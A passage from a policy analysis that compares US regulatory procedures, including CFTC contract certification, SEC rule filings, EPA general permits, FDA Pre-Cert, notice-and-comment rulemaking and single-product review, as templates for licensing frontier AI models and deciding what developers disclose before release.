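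An exchange needs only one business day to launch a contract, but the CFTC must then meet several deadlines to remove it. The CFTC admitted in its proposal that contracts contrary to the public interest may trade during a review, because the statute doesn't require an exchange to suspend them. If the agency then prohibits a contract, traders have their positions closed out.

A system of notices also depends on firms filing properly. In November 2026 the CFTC was examining whether Kalshi had correctly notified it of proposed contracts, including some about the weather, according to EconoTimes.

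For AI, the dispute with the states may matter as much as the timetable. Certification determines when an exchange may list a contract under CFTC rules, but it has not stopped Utah from bringing criminal charges. A federal developer licence would leave companies with the same uncertainty unless Congress specified whether a completed waiting period overrides state law.

### Stock exchanges

American stock exchanges register with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and write rules for their own markets, covering matters such as fees, trading hours and the kinds of product they may list. Section 19(b) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 requires exchanges to file every proposed rule change with the SEC, which publishes the proposal and invites comments, usually for 21 days.

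Within 45 days of publication, the SEC must approve the change, reject it or open formal proceedings. It can extend this to 90 days if it gives reasons or the exchange agrees. If it opens formal proceedings, it has up to 180 days from publication to decide, which can be extended to 240. If the SEC misses the last applicable deadline, the change legally counts as approved.

Congress tightened this timetable in 2010 so that the SEC could not delay a filing by putting off the start of the review period. If an exchange posts its proposal on its website, the SEC has 15 days to send the notice for official publication. If the SEC misses that deadline, the review period runs from the date of the website posting. The SEC must also return a badly prepared filing within seven business days, or within 21 days if the proposal is unusually long and is complex or novel. These provisions address the problem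 of endless document requests, which could turn a release notice for an AI model into an application.

Some changes, including new fees, interpretations of existing rules and purely administrative matters, take effect as soon as the exchange files them. SEC rules add a class of uncontroversial changes. The exchange must notify the SEC at least five business days before filing one, and normally waits 30 days after filing before using the new rule. The public can comment on all these changes, and the SEC can suspend a change within 60 days of filing and open proceedings. A similar class would suit small updates to a model that stays on its developer's servers, which the regulator could review while they are in use.

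Outsiders may have no way to appeal when the regulator lets a filing in the immediate class stand. Companies that bought market data from the exchanges could comment on the exchanges' fees, but when they challenged the fees in court, a federal appeals court held in *NetCoalition v. SEC* (2013) that it had no power to review the SEC's decision to leave them in force. An AI statute that counts a regulator's silence as consent should specify whether members of the public can challenge that silence.

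The slower route can become product licensing. An exchange needed a rule change to list a fund that held bitcoin. The SEC rejected the first such filing, made in 2016, and more than 20 later ones, mainly because it doubted that the exchanges could detect manipulation of the bitcoin market. In 2023 a federal appeals court found one of the rejections arbitrary, because the SEC had approved similar funds that held bitcoin futures. The SEC approved the first group of funds holding bitcoin itself in January 2024, more than seven years after the first filing. In 2025 it approved general standards that let exchanges list many such funds without a separate rule change for each.

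The SEC had at most 240 days to decide on each of those filings, but it could still refuse them, and exchanges had to start again after each refusal. Even a single eight-month review would be hard to apply to AI models, since a developer may have replaced a model before the review ended.

### General permits for building sites

The Clean Water Act forbids anyone to discharge pollutants into protected waters from a pipe, ditch or similar source without a permit. Rain washes soil and chemicals off thousands of building sites, and individual permits for all of them would overwhelm the regulators. The EPA and the states therefore write general permits, each covering a whole class of sites. The regulator publishes a draft, takes comments for at least 30 days and issues a final permit that lasts up to five years. Each site then joins by filing a notice of intent.

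The EPA's 2022 construction permit covers sites that disturb an acre or more, in places where the EPA runs the programme itself. The builder must write a plan for controlling run-off before filing a notice with the EPA. The builder may start work 14 days after the EPA confirms that it has received a complete notice, unless the agency delays or denies permission. The EPA can also require a particular site to apply for an individual permit, and any interested person can petition it to do so. The public can therefore single out a dangerous project without a comment period for every site.

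The general permit is only loosely analogous to a developer licence, because nobody examines the builder. The permit covers a kind of activity, and any operator that accepts its conditions may normally use it. It is the clearest example of how a government can consult the public once on the conditions and then rely on short notices.

Courts have disagreed about whether the public must have a say on notices filed under a general permit. In 2003 a federal appeals court ruled on general permits for small towns' storm drains. Each town's notice set out its own programme for reducing pollution, and the court held that these notices were in effect permit applications. The regulator had to review them, and the public had a right to see them and ask for a hearing. In 2005 another appeals court held that notices from building sites did not need public comment. Since the EPA changed its rules for towns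 in 2016, a regulator has had to either put all the requirements in the general permit or take comments on the extra requirements it sets for each town.

A frontier developer is more like one of those towns than like a builder, because the state laws on frontier AI let each large developer write its own safety framework. A comment period on the general rules would therefore not cover the details that matter most. The regulator could address this by taking comments on each company's framework when it grants or renews the licence, but not on later release notices.

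Regulators also have a poor record of checking results under general permits. A National Research Council panel concluded in 2009 that the EPA's approach to stormwater was unlikely to control the pollution adequately. Officials learn where the sites are during the waiting period, but someone still has to visit them. The Clean Water Act partly makes up for missing inspections by letting citizens sue operators who break their permits. Outsiders would find this harder with AI, because they can sample a muddy stream but usually cannot see how a company stores its model's weights.

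### The FDA's attempt to certify software makers

The FDA began its Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program in 2017. Device law required a fresh submission for many new products and significant changes, while software companies released updates every few weeks. The FDA proposed to examine the company first and then ask for less evidence about each product. It chose nine participants from more than 100 interested companies: Apple, Fitbit, Johnson & Johnson, Pear Therapeutics, Phosphorus, Roche, Samsung, Tidepool and Verily.

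The design had four parts. FDA staff would appraise a company on patient safety, product quality, clinical responsibility, cybersecurity and its readiness to find and fix problems. They would then decide, based on each product's risk, whether it needed a review before sale. A certified company could launch some low-risk software without review and would get a shorter review for riskier products. Finally, the company would collect data on how its products performed in use, which could confirm or undermine the original appraisal.

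The FDA could not simply put Pre-Cert into practice, because the statute still required it to judge devices one by one. Three senators questioned its legal authority in 2018. The agency tested its ideas through an existing route for new kinds of low- and moderate-risk devices, which left it few products to study. Participation was also voluntary, so the FDA had to rely on what companies agreed to share. No company brought a product to market with a Pre-Cert certificate alone.

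The FDA ended the pilot with a final report in September 2022. It concluded that fast-changing software could benefit from a new approach to regulation, but that the agency could not carry out the Pre-Cert model without new legislation. Later that year Congress gave the FDA express authority for change control plans.

The pilot therefore failed mainly for legal reasons. It did not establish whether a good appraisal of a company predicts that its next product will be safe. To find out, the FDA would have needed to follow many products from appraised and unappraised companies for years, and it had only a handful. Supporters of developer licences for AI can fairly say that the idea never had a proper trial, but they cannot cite Pre-Cert as evidence that appraising the company can replace testing the product.

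### The four schemes compared

The Pre-Cert column describes what the FDA planned, since the scheme never came into force.

| | Futures exchanges | Stock exchanges | Building sites | Pre-Cert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is licensed | The exchange | The exchange | Any site operator that accepts the general permit | The software company |
| What the firm files | The contract's terms, a certification and an analysis | A proposed rule change, with reasons | A notice of intent to follow the permit | Evidence about the company, then a shorter file on riskier products |
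| Length of the wait | One business day; some event contracts face a 90-day review, which can run during trading | None for fees; usually 30 days for uncontroversial changes; up to 240 days after publication for others | 14 days under the EPA's 2022 permit | None for some low-risk products; a short review for others |
| Public comment | Optional; the CFTC has invited it in disputed cases | On every filing, though sometimes after the change takes effect | On the general permit, and normally not on each site | On the design of the programme only |
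| What silence means | The contract may trade | The change takes effect | Work may start | The FDA never settled this |
| Known failures | Disputed contracts can trade during review; a court struck down the 2023 election order; states still prosecute | Repeated refusals kept bitcoin funds out for years; outsiders cannot appeal a failure to suspend fees | Weak checks on results; disputes over notices that the public never saw | Too little legal authority and too few products to test |

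### What would carry over to AI models

A legislature could copy the administrative parts almost unchanged, including the SEC's short deadline for returning a bad filing and the exchange's duty to post its filing at once, minus any passages that could help an attacker. The public could comment mainly on the general rules and on each company's framework, with a right to petition for a closer look at one release. The CFTC's experience partly supports this division. An early request for comment on its general rule drew about 3,500 submissions, about 300 of them detailed, compared with 25 letters on the ErisX contracts. Some of the difference must come from the growth of the market between the two.

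The very short waits would suit frontier models less well. One day's notice works for futures partly because a contract consists of its terms, so the filing contains nearly everything officials need to decide whether to act. The same is largely true of a stock exchange's rule, and engineers have long known how to keep soil on a building site. Nobody can learn what a frontier model will do by reading a description of it. A release notice would contain the developer's account of its tests, and officials would need time with the model to check that account.

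General permits and class certifications also spare regulators from examining thousands of similar sites or contracts. Only a few companies develop frontier models, so a regulator with enough staff could examine each major release individually, but it would need the lighter procedures for frequent small updates.

All three working schemes rely heavily on correction afterwards. The CFTC can order an exchange to delist a contract and close out the traders' positions. People may lose money, but courts and exchanges can calculate the losses and sometimes repay them. The SEC can suspend a new fee, and the EPA can stop work on a site, though it can't always clean up a polluted river. Continuing a review after release also makes some sense for a model on its developer's own servers, but it would come too late if a user had already used it to get instructions for a weapon or break into a hospital's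 computers.

A developer can't withdraw weights that others have downloaded. Under the CFTC's procedure, the regulator could open a review after the release, ask the company to suspend the download, and issue a prohibition on day 90, when the model might already be on thousands of machines. A regulator of open weights would need the power to order a stay before publication, and an official who could use it within days. That power would have to cover more than false certification, since a developer can honestly certify a model that later turns out to be dangerous.

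## Notice-and-comment rulemaking: its steps, its length and its record

The EPA takes comments on its draft general permits, and the CFTC received thousands on its rule for event contracts. Section 553 of the Administrative Procedure Act sets out a similar process for most binding federal rules. The section is barely a page long, but an important rule usually takes years because courts, presidents and later statutes have added greatly to the work it requires.

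### From proposal to binding rule

The agency first publishes a notice of proposed rulemaking in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal. The U.S. Code's *Rule making* (2023) requires the notice to give the legal authority for the rule and its terms or "a description of the subjects and issues involved". Since 2023 the agency must also post online a plain-language summary of no more than 100 words.

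Interested people may then send in "written data, views, or arguments". The agency decides whether to also hold a hearing. Section 553 sets no minimum length for the comment period. Soon after the Act passed, the Department of Justice (1947) wrote in a manual that the section's purpose was to guarantee the public an opportunity to participate in rulemaking.

After considering the comments, the agency publishes the final rule with "a concise general statement" of its basis and purpose. Courts require the agency to answer every significant comment, which roughly means any comment that would be a reason to change the rule if it were correct. The agency doesn't have to agree with the comment. The statement for a major rule can run to hundreds of pages.

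The final rule may differ from the proposal, but only in ways that a careful reader of the proposal could have foreseen. Lawyers call this the "logical outgrowth" test. If an agency wants to make larger changes after reading the comments, it has to publish a new proposal and take comments again.

Most rules take effect at least 30 days after publication. The Congressional Review Act requires 60 days for major rules, including those likely to affect the economy by $100 million or more a year. It also allows Congress to cancel a rule by joint resolution if the president signs it. Agencies count the 60 days differently. In April 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that the Department of Health and Human Services sometimes starts counting when the Federal Register displays a rule for public inspection, before official publication. This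 leaves Congress less time to consider the rule.

Anyone the rule harms can then sue. A court will set the rule aside if it finds the agency's reasoning arbitrary or capricious, and the court judges that reasoning on the record the agency had when it decided. An agency can lose because it left one comment unanswered. In *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), the Supreme Court suspended a federal plan to reduce air pollution from 23 states. Commenters had asked whether the plan would still make sense if some states dropped out, and the Court thought the EPA had probably failed to give a reasoned answer.

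The same procedure applies when an agency changes or repeals a rule (Congressional Research Service, 2016). A regulator that set a computing threshold for frontier models by rule would ordinarily need another round of comments to change it. Section 553 also lets any interested person petition an agency to issue, amend or repeal a rule, so an outside researcher could petition the regulator to update an obsolete test.

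### Ways to go faster

Section 553 contains several exceptions. Three of them matter particularly for AI, where the facts can change quickly and some of them are secret.

An agency may skip notice and comment if it finds, for good cause, that they would be "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest", but it must publish its reasons with the rule. Agencies usually do this through an interim final rule, which takes effect first and is open to comment afterwards. GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2026) counted 1,177 major rules between January 2013 and January 2025, of which 116 were interim final rules issued without a proposal. Agencies cited good cause for 82 of these. They asked for comments on almost all of the rules GAO reviewed, but a 2012 GAO review had found that they did not always respond to the comments they received.

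A regulator would have a strong case for good cause if it discovered that current models could guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus. The Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in *Biden v. Missouri* (2022) for a rule requiring staff at many health facilities to be vaccinated before the winter, even though officials had spent about two months preparing it. The general speed of AI development would be a weaker reason, because a regulator could cite it at any time and would never have to take comments first.

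Agencies may also have become more willing to use the exception since the period GAO's figures cover. In an April 2025 memorandum, the president told agencies to skip the comment period when repealing rules they considered unlawful, where the good cause exception allowed it. In *No Further Comment*, Balla and Bunea (2026) accept that public comment may need reform but warn that some current efforts threaten practices that support good government.

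Interpretive rules and general statements of policy are also exempt. An AI regulator could use one to say which tests for biological risk it considers adequate, and revise it as soon as a better test appeared. Such a document can explain an existing duty but not create a new one. A company that used a different test could still argue that it had complied, and a court might refuse to enforce the guidance if officials treated it as binding. The exemption therefore suits technical detail that supplements a rule.

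Section 553 does not apply to the extent that a rule involves a military or foreign affairs function. Agencies cited this exception for three of the 116 interim final rules in GAO's count. For AI, the exception might cover arrangements for sharing test results with allied governments, or procedures for testing a model with classified information. It would probably not cover ordinary requirements for commercial releases merely because models also have military uses.

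Congress can also exempt rules from notice and comment by statute. It has done so for export controls, and the Commerce Department relied on that exemption in January 2025 when it restricted exports of advanced chips and of the weights of the largest closed models. The department invited comments only after publishing the rule. In May, under a new administration, the department announced that it would rescind the rule.

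The direct final rule is a milder shortcut. The agency publishes the rule together with a matching proposal, and the rule takes effect on a fixed date unless someone submits an adverse comment, in which case the agency must withdraw it before that date. GAO found only 12 major rules of this kind, 11 of them energy standards from one department, and no agency reported an adverse comment on any of them. This procedure might work for correcting a definition, but changing the threshold for frontier models would almost certainly draw an objection.

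### How long it takes

The comment period itself is short. GAO's *Tax Regulations* (2026) examined ten randomly chosen proposed tax regulations and found comment periods of 46 to 92 days, with a median of 61.5. A 1993 executive order recommends at least 60 days in most cases.

The agency's own work takes much longer. GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2009) traced 16 important rules from four agencies, all completed between January 2006 and May 2008. On average, these rules took just over four years from the first official work to the final rule. The table lists six of them.

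| Rule | Agency | First work to proposal | Proposal to final rule | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online forums for shareholders | SEC | 3 months | 5 months | 8 months |
| Human space flight | Department of Transportation | 11 months | 1 year | 1 year 11 months |
| Fuel economy of light trucks | Department of Transportation | 1 year 8 months | 8 months | 2 years 4 months |
| Ethylene oxide emissions | EPA | 3 years 8 months | 6 months | 4 years 2 months |
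| Dietary supplements | FDA | 6 years 1 month | 4 years 3 months | 10 years 4 months |
| Drug labels for physicians | FDA | 8 years 10 months | 5 years 1 month | 13 years 11 months |

A 60-day comment period would be about 4 per cent of the four-year average. For the 16 rules, agencies spent on average a little over two and a half years preparing the proposal and a little over a year and a half between the proposal and the final rule. The sample is too small to represent the whole government, and the starting dates are the agencies' own estimates. Officials told GAO that staff sometimes work on an issue for years before the rulemaking officially begins, so the true times may be longer.

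During those years, economists estimate costs and benefits, lawyers check the agency's authority, and managers review successive drafts. The EPA tracked 14 internal milestones before it published a proposal. The White House also reviews significant rules twice, before the proposal and before the final rule. According to the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *A note on rule reviews at OMB*, a review tends to take about two and a half months, so the two reviews can take more than twice as long as the comment period. The SEC, the fastest of the four agencies, was exempt from this review at the time.

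Later figures vary with the starting point and the kind of rule. Public Citizen's *Regulatory Delays Reach New Heights*, a 2016 analysis of more than 20 years of the government's regulatory agenda, found that rules with large economic effects took an average of 2.4 years, and those completed in 2015 took an average of 3.4 years. Public Citizen campaigns for stronger regulation and published the figures to criticize delay. Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* (2016), a commentary on the same work, adds that the average exceeded four years when an agency asked for comments on an early outline before writing its proposal. The outline may not have caused the delay, because agencies tend to publish one when a subject is unusually difficult.

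The Cato Institute, which is generally sceptical of regulation, found a median of only 13 months in its data, although a few almost immediate rules pulled that figure down. It considers long delays a problem of particular agencies. The median rule from the office that runs Medicare took just over a year, while the Occupational Safety and Health Administration took about a decade for each of the four rules it completed, largely because it expected industry to resist. FRTracker's *Regulatory Velocity*, an experimental website, gives a median of 168 days from proposal to final rule for 100 recent rules. It looks back only 24 months, so it may well miss slower rules.

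An AI regulator's first important standards would probably take about two years if Congress set a deadline, and longer without one. The rules for human space flight, which also dealt with a new and dangerous technology, took 23 months. GAO found that deadlines and support from senior managers speed up a rule, while complex or novel subjects slow it down. Frontier AI is both complex and novel, and some of the companies the standards would cover are very rich.

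### Who comments, and whether it changes anything

Anyone can comment, but drafting a useful comment on a 200-page proposal takes expertise and time. Lobby groups and national advocacy organisations, which Holm and Goodwin (2025) call "repeat players", do it regularly. A study by Yackee and Yackee found that only comments from business influenced the content of final rules.

Fan and Yao (2026), in *Who Gets Heeded?*, studied how EPA proposals changed after public comment by dividing them into individual obligations, such as a deadline or an emissions limit. They used language models to match more than 70,000 comments to these obligations, then checked how each obligation had changed in the final rule. The EPA revised 69 per cent of the obligations that five or more commenters had addressed, compared with 51.5 per cent of the rest.

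Part of that difference comes from comparing different rulemakings rather than from the influence of comments, since a controversial proposal may attract more comments and also need more revision. When Fan and Yao compared obligations within the same rulemaking, the association was smaller and could have been due to chance. Whether commenters supported or opposed an obligation made no clear difference to whether it was revised. Most of the revisions concerned obligations that no commenter in the sample had mentioned.

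This last result probably understates the influence of comments. Over half of all EPA comments consist only of an attachment, and many organisations submit their detailed analysis this way. The researchers recovered the text of only 1,634 attachments from the rulemakings they studied, so some obligations that appear to have drawn no comment may have been discussed in a long technical letter missing from the data. Agencies also change rules for other reasons. In GAO's earlier sample, White House review led to changes in 10 of the 12 rules it covered, including changes to the regulatory text in five of them.

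Love, whose work Fan and Yao summarise, examined 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. About a third of the comments that agencies cited came with a corresponding change to the rule, though the agency might have made some of those changes anyway. Another study, of important financial rules, found that most comments gave the agency information and few contained threats to go to court or to Congress.

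The best reason to take comments on AI standards is probably the information they provide. A biologist may notice that a proposed test measures textbook knowledge and ignores practical skill. A small developer may point out that a reporting duty written for a company with thousands of employees would take up half of its own staff. Officials can use either comment whether or not anyone else makes the same point. A comment period is much less useful as a measure of public opinion, because the people who take part are not a representative sample and some comments may be submitted under the names of people who don't exist.

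### Twenty-two million comments on net neutrality

In 2017 the FCC proposed to repeal its net neutrality rules, which prevented internet providers from blocking or slowing particular websites. The agency received more than 22 million comments. The New York Attorney General later concluded that nearly 18 million of them were fake, as Arbel (2021) reported for the Associated Press.

Fake comments were submitted both for and against the repeal. Large internet providers paid more than $4 million to marketing firms, called lead generators, to find people willing to support it, according to Today's General Counsel's *AG Report* (2021). The firms produced 8.5 million fake comments. Law & Crime reports that these used the names and personal details of real people without their consent. The investigators found no evidence that the internet providers knew about the fraud. A single college student in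 California submitted about 7.7 million comments opposing the repeal. The Daily Beast's *The FCC Got 22 Million Comments on Net Neutrality* puts the fake share of the whole docket at 81 per cent.

The FCC voted for the repeal, as its chairman had wanted from the start, and there is little sign that the fake comments decided the outcome. In *Mozilla v. FCC* (2019), a federal appeals court upheld most of the repeal but sent part of it back because the FCC had not properly considered the effect on public safety. A California county and its fire service were among the commenters who had raised this issue. Their comments mattered more in court than millions of form letters because an agency must respond to arguments but doesn't have to count how many commenters take each side.

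The fraud still did damage. People found their names attached to opinions they did not hold, and officials had to search for real arguments among millions of fake comments. Newspapers and politicians often cite comment totals as if they were poll results, so fake comments can help a campaign even if the agency ignores them.

### Comments written and sorted by AI

Software can usually find and group identical form letters. Language models make this harder because they can word the same point differently for each person. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) faced this problem after proposing a rule on digital asset transactions in August 2023. It received 44,821 comments, and some commenters said they had used AI, according to GAO. Others complained that AI-written submissions were drowning out their own.

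The IRS finished the rule in two parts in 2024, and officials told GAO that the volume of comments had not substantially changed their timetable. They had enough staff at the time. They also said that they could not identify comments written with AI and must consider every unique comment, whoever or whatever wrote it. The agency has no AI tool for sorting comments and has used its software for finding near-duplicates on only about five rules.

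It is uncertain how common AI-written comments are. Political Wire's *AI-Powered Emails Invade Public Comments Process* (2026) quotes a Bloomberg report that campaigns on energy projects and environmental rules often use automation and AI, and that some agencies are considering ways to screen the resulting comments. The Technology Policy Institute's *AI Isn’t Flooding FCC Comments (At Least Not Yet)* reports that a detection program flagged very few comments in two recent FCC proceedings as AI-written. One proceeding had only 61 comments, and organised campaigns seldom target dockets that small. The post discloses that an AI model wrote it.

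AI could also help people comment for the first time. Arsenault and Kreps (2026) suggest in *Whose voice counts?* that language models might help ordinary citizens understand a dense proposal and draft a useful response. They also warn that experienced organisations may use the same tools better and increase their advantage.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Comment Integrity and Management Act* (2026), a bill to help agencies manage mass and computer-generated comments, describes mass comments as "a vital part of the regulatory process". The House passed an earlier version in 2024. The Administrative Conference of the United States has recommended that agencies flag computer-generated comments and consider posting a single copy of identical letters.

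Some agencies already use AI to read public comments. In 2024 the Department of Health and Human Services used language models to analyse comments on a rule for Head Start, the federal preschool programme. *DOCKET* (2026), a paper on testing AI tools for policy feedback, cites the department's published code. The Society of Environmental Journalists' *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* reports that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention also uses generative AI to analyse comments, and that former officials warn that courts may overturn decisions made with such tools.

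*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) proposes that software group comments by the issues they raise. Officials could then count form letters as a sign of public interest without treating each one as separate technical evidence. The paper predicts that this would make rulemaking faster. It would help with a docket of 45,000 comments, but reading comments is only one part of the work after a proposal, and agencies often spend longer on the work before the proposal. The software might also file an unusual and important objection under a common heading, where nobody reads it. An agency could reduce that risk by having staff read every comment from a technical expert in full, along with a random sample of the rest.

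### Asking the public about AI standards

Governments have already sought public comment on general questions of frontier AI policy. In October 2023 the US president ordered the Commerce Department to consult on powerful models whose weights anyone can download. The department's telecommunications agency, the NTIA, accepted comments for 35 days, from 21 February to 27 March 2024.

NTIA's *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) asked dozens of questions, including whether anyone could regain control over weights that had already spread and how long an open model usually takes to match a closed one. It also asked which tests would show the risks of publishing weights and whether 10^26 computing operations was a useful long-term threshold. Outsiders could answer all of these without access to any unreleased model. The NTIA reported in July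 2024, nine months after the order. It advised against restricting open weights for now and recommended that the government monitor the risks.

This consultation did not lead directly to a binding rule, so the NTIA had no proposed text to defend and no legal duty to answer each significant comment, which helps explain the speed. A regulator could hold a similar consultation before drafting its standards, though that would add to the total time.

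California has asked for comment on a narrower subject, the definitions in SB 53. For its yearly review of them, the California Department of Technology used an online form to invite views on the terms "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". It would review only input received before 1 June 2026, and its first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027. The statute requires it to consider whether a company can tell before training that a definition will cover it, how simple the definition is to apply, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. These are good subjects for public comment, because companies, auditors and academics each know something different about how a definition would work in practice. But seven months between the last comments and the recommendations is a long time in this field, and the legislature would take up the recommendations only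 after that.

Both consultations also asked people not to submit confidential information, because the responses would be public. The developers who know most about frontier models may be unwilling to publish their best evidence, such as an unreleased test result or a weakness in their safeguards. A regulator writing standards would need a way to receive this material confidentially. It would also need to publish a summary detailed enough for others to challenge, because courts expect an agency to disclose the main evidence behind a rule.

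### What a licensing law could leave to rulemaking

These difficulties are manageable for standards that apply to every licensed developer. The regulator could take comments on what a safety framework must contain, which dangers a company must test for, who may act as an outside tester, and what changes to a model require a new release notice. It would do this once for each standard and again for each important change. Even if the rulemaking takes two years, a requirement to have independent experts attack a model's safeguards should still make sense when the rule takes effect. A list of particular tests might be outdated by then, so the regulator should put it in guidance.

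A full rulemaking for each model would be unworkable. Even with a proposal ready on the first day, a 30-day comment period, a month to respond to the comments and the usual 30-day wait would add up to three months. Every rule in GAO's sample that took comments between proposal and final rule needed at least about five months, and most took much longer. If the developer changed the model in that time, the agency might have to ask for comments again. Every later improvement would require an amendment to the rule, with another proposal and another wait. Licensing decisions are adjudications and don't ordinarily require these steps, although one federal regulator does approve standard reactor designs by rulemaking.

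The harder problem with general standards is the period before they exist. If a licensing law took effect at once and the first standards took two years, officials would have to decide on licence applications with little to judge them by. Congress could avoid this by writing a few basic duties into the statute and telling the regulator to issue the rest as interim final rules within, say, six months. The regulator would take comments while those rules were in force. An expiry date would give it a reason to read the comments and replace the interim rules with permanent ones. Temporary IRS regulations already expire after three years.

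## Asking the public about a single model

Some federal agencies already ask the public about one application or product at a time. The FCC takes objections to individual radio and television licences. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) takes comments on reactor designs, the EPA on new chemicals, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) on aircraft features that its general rules don't cover.

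### Objecting to a broadcaster

When the FCC accepts an application for a broadcasting licence, it issues a public notice, and federal law bars it from granting the licence for the next 30 days. The U.S. Code lets any "party in interest" petition the FCC to deny the application, and any deadline the FCC sets for petitions must be at least 30 days after the notice. The FCC's rule for wireless licences that it doesn't auction, which FindLaw reproduces, allows exactly 30 days, and a major change to the application restarts the period.

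A petition against an FCC licence must allege specific facts, supported by a sworn statement from someone with first-hand knowledge of them. If it raises a substantial and material question of fact, the FCC must hold a hearing, so one well-documented petition can have more influence than thousands of letters. Otherwise, the FCC can deny the petition with brief reasons and grant the licence.

For years the FCC recognised challengers to a broadcast licence as parties in interest only if they were competitors who would lose money or stations whose signals would suffer interference. In 1966 a federal appeals court extended this status to viewers in Jackson, Mississippi, who accused the local television station WLBT of racial discrimination in its programmes. The station's owner eventually lost the licence. A statute on AI would also have to settle who may object, which is harder because a general-purpose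 model may affect almost anyone. The simplest answer would be to ask objectors for specific evidence rather than proof of a personal stake.

### Approving a reactor design by rule

The NRC certifies a standard reactor design by issuing a rule. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Administrative review of applications* requires it to publish the proposed certification for comment and allows it to hold a hearing. The certification doesn't permit anyone to build a reactor. A company that wants to build and operate a plant can pick the certified design and then apply to the NRC for a licence (Fortune, 2023).

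NRC's *NuScale Small Modular Reactor Design Certification* (2023) shows how public comment worked for one small reactor. NuScale Power applied at the end of 2016, and the NRC published the proposed rule in July 2021. It allowed 60 days for comment, then added 45. It received nine submissions, of which six favoured the rule, one opposed it and two only asked questions. Four came from private citizens, two from industry groups, two from science advocacy groups and one from a labour union. The final rule appeared in January 2023, about six years after the application, and the 105-day comment period took up about 5 per cent of that time.

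One public commenter noticed that the proposal had left out an exemption from a leakage test, and the NRC added it. But the agency's own review found the most serious technical problems, including that NuScale had not shown that the tubes in its steam generators would stay intact when the flow of water through them oscillated. The NRC left this and two narrower issues for whoever applies to build the plant.

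In return for the long review, NuScale's customers get some protection, because opponents of a particular plant generally can't reopen questions that the certification has settled. Developers of AI models might ask for the same protection after a comment period. A regulator should refuse, because users will keep finding new abilities in a model after its release.

### Listing a new chemical

A company that wants to make a new chemical must first send the EPA a notice. The EPA lists new notices in the Federal Register, usually in monthly batches, and takes comments for 30 days. Companies often claim the chemical's exact identity as a trade secret, so readers may see only a generic name.

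The law gives the EPA 90 days to review a notice. The EPA can take up to 180 days, and it often gets the applicant's permission to take longer, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump's EPA to Expand Actions to Speed New Chemical Reviews*. GAO's *New Chemicals Program* (2025) reports that the EPA finished fewer than 10 per cent of its 2017–2022 reviews within 90 days, even though the 90 days begin only when the EPA decides the notice is complete. Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid Year Update* (2026) puts the backlog at 571 submissions on 1 June 2026, which is more than the 434 notices and exemption requests that companies sent the EPA in the 2024 fiscal year.

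Congress caused part of the delay when it amended the law in 2016. Before then, a company could start production if the EPA did nothing for 90 days. The amended law forbids production until the EPA has made a formal finding on the chemical's risks, and EPA officials told GAO that this greatly increased their work. The statutory review period stayed at 90 days, but companies now needed a licence for each product instead of only having to give notice. Public comment doesn't seem to be slowing these reviews. Most of the 19 manufacturers that GAO interviewed had experienced delays, which they blamed on understaffing, inexpert reviewers and other factors.

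### Writing a rule for one aircraft

The FAA certifies each type of aircraft against general safety rules. If a new design has a feature that those rules don't cover, the agency writes "special conditions" for that model. The Federal Aviation Regulations' *What public comment procedures does the FAA follow for Special Conditions?* states that the FAA invites comments on these conditions, even though the Administrative Procedure Act doesn't require notice and comment on a rule for a single product. The agency may issue the conditions first and take comments afterwards if an earlier comment period would significantly delay delivery of the aircraft, or if the public has already had a chance to comment on the same substance.

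The FAA used the second exception for a Gulfstream business jet whose passengers and crew share an oxygen supply. The special conditions in the Federal Register (2026) took effect on 17 March, and it accepted comments until 1 May. The agency had published much the same conditions several times before and had never received a substantive comment.

ZeroAvia's electric aircraft engine went through the longer procedure. The company applied in May 2024, the FAA proposed special conditions in January 2026, and the final version appeared 69 days later in the Federal Register (2026). The FAA could draw on an industry standard and on the conditions it had set for another company's electric engines. Once it has issued enough special conditions on the same subject, it can turn them into general rules. The Department of Transportation notes that in June 2026 the FAA proposed an update to its standards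 for large aircraft that would reduce the number of special conditions.

The FAA asks a narrower question than the other agencies do. It publishes a proposed requirement for one unfamiliar feature of an aircraft and asks whether the requirement is right, rather than whether the aircraft is safe. An engineer can judge the requirement without flying the plane.

| Agency | What outsiders see | Time for comment | Who may object | What an objection can do |
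|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCC | The application | At least 30 days after the notice | Any party in interest; others informally | Force a hearing, if it raises a serious question of fact |
| NRC | The design, except sensitive parts, and the draft rule | 105 days for NuScale | Anyone | Change the rule or require an answer |
| EPA | A short listing, often with a generic chemical name | 30 days | Anyone | Inform the review |
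| FAA | The proposed requirement for the new feature | 45 days for the Gulfstream, after the conditions took effect | Anyone | Change the requirement |

These agencies can manage with few comments because their own staff do the technical review. A famous AI model would attract far more attention than a steam generator, and a regulator would have to plan for form letters and computer-written comments like those already sent to rulemaking dockets.

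### What a developer could publish before release

California, New York and Illinois do not require public comment on individual AI models before release, and neither does the European Union's AI Act. SB 1047 would not have required it, and no prominent bill since then appears to, so a legislature that wanted such a requirement would have to design it from scratch.

The obvious document to publish is a draft system card, the report in which a developer describes a new model's tests, results and safeguards. Developers already publish system cards at launch, so a comment period would mostly mean publishing them earlier. The register that McKernon and colleagues propose would also contain a description of the model's architecture, the hardware, the security around its key components and the plans for monitoring it after deployment. They want the register to be "pragmatically confidential and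 secure", and much of its content would be unsuitable for a public notice.

| Subject | Could be public before release | Should stay with the regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous abilities | Which dangers the company tested for, who ran the tests, the method in outline, the results and their margin of error | Test questions and answers that would teach someone to make a weapon |
| Safeguards | What the model should refuse, how many layers of protection it has, how often they failed | Methods that still get round the safeguards, and the settings of the monitoring system |
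| Use | Intended users, forbidden uses, connected tools, whether the weights will be published | Customer names and contract terms |
| The model itself | Its general type and how it differs from the last one | Detailed architecture, training methods and data sources |
| Security | The standard the company follows and an auditor's conclusion | Where the weights are, who can reach them and any unrepaired weakness |

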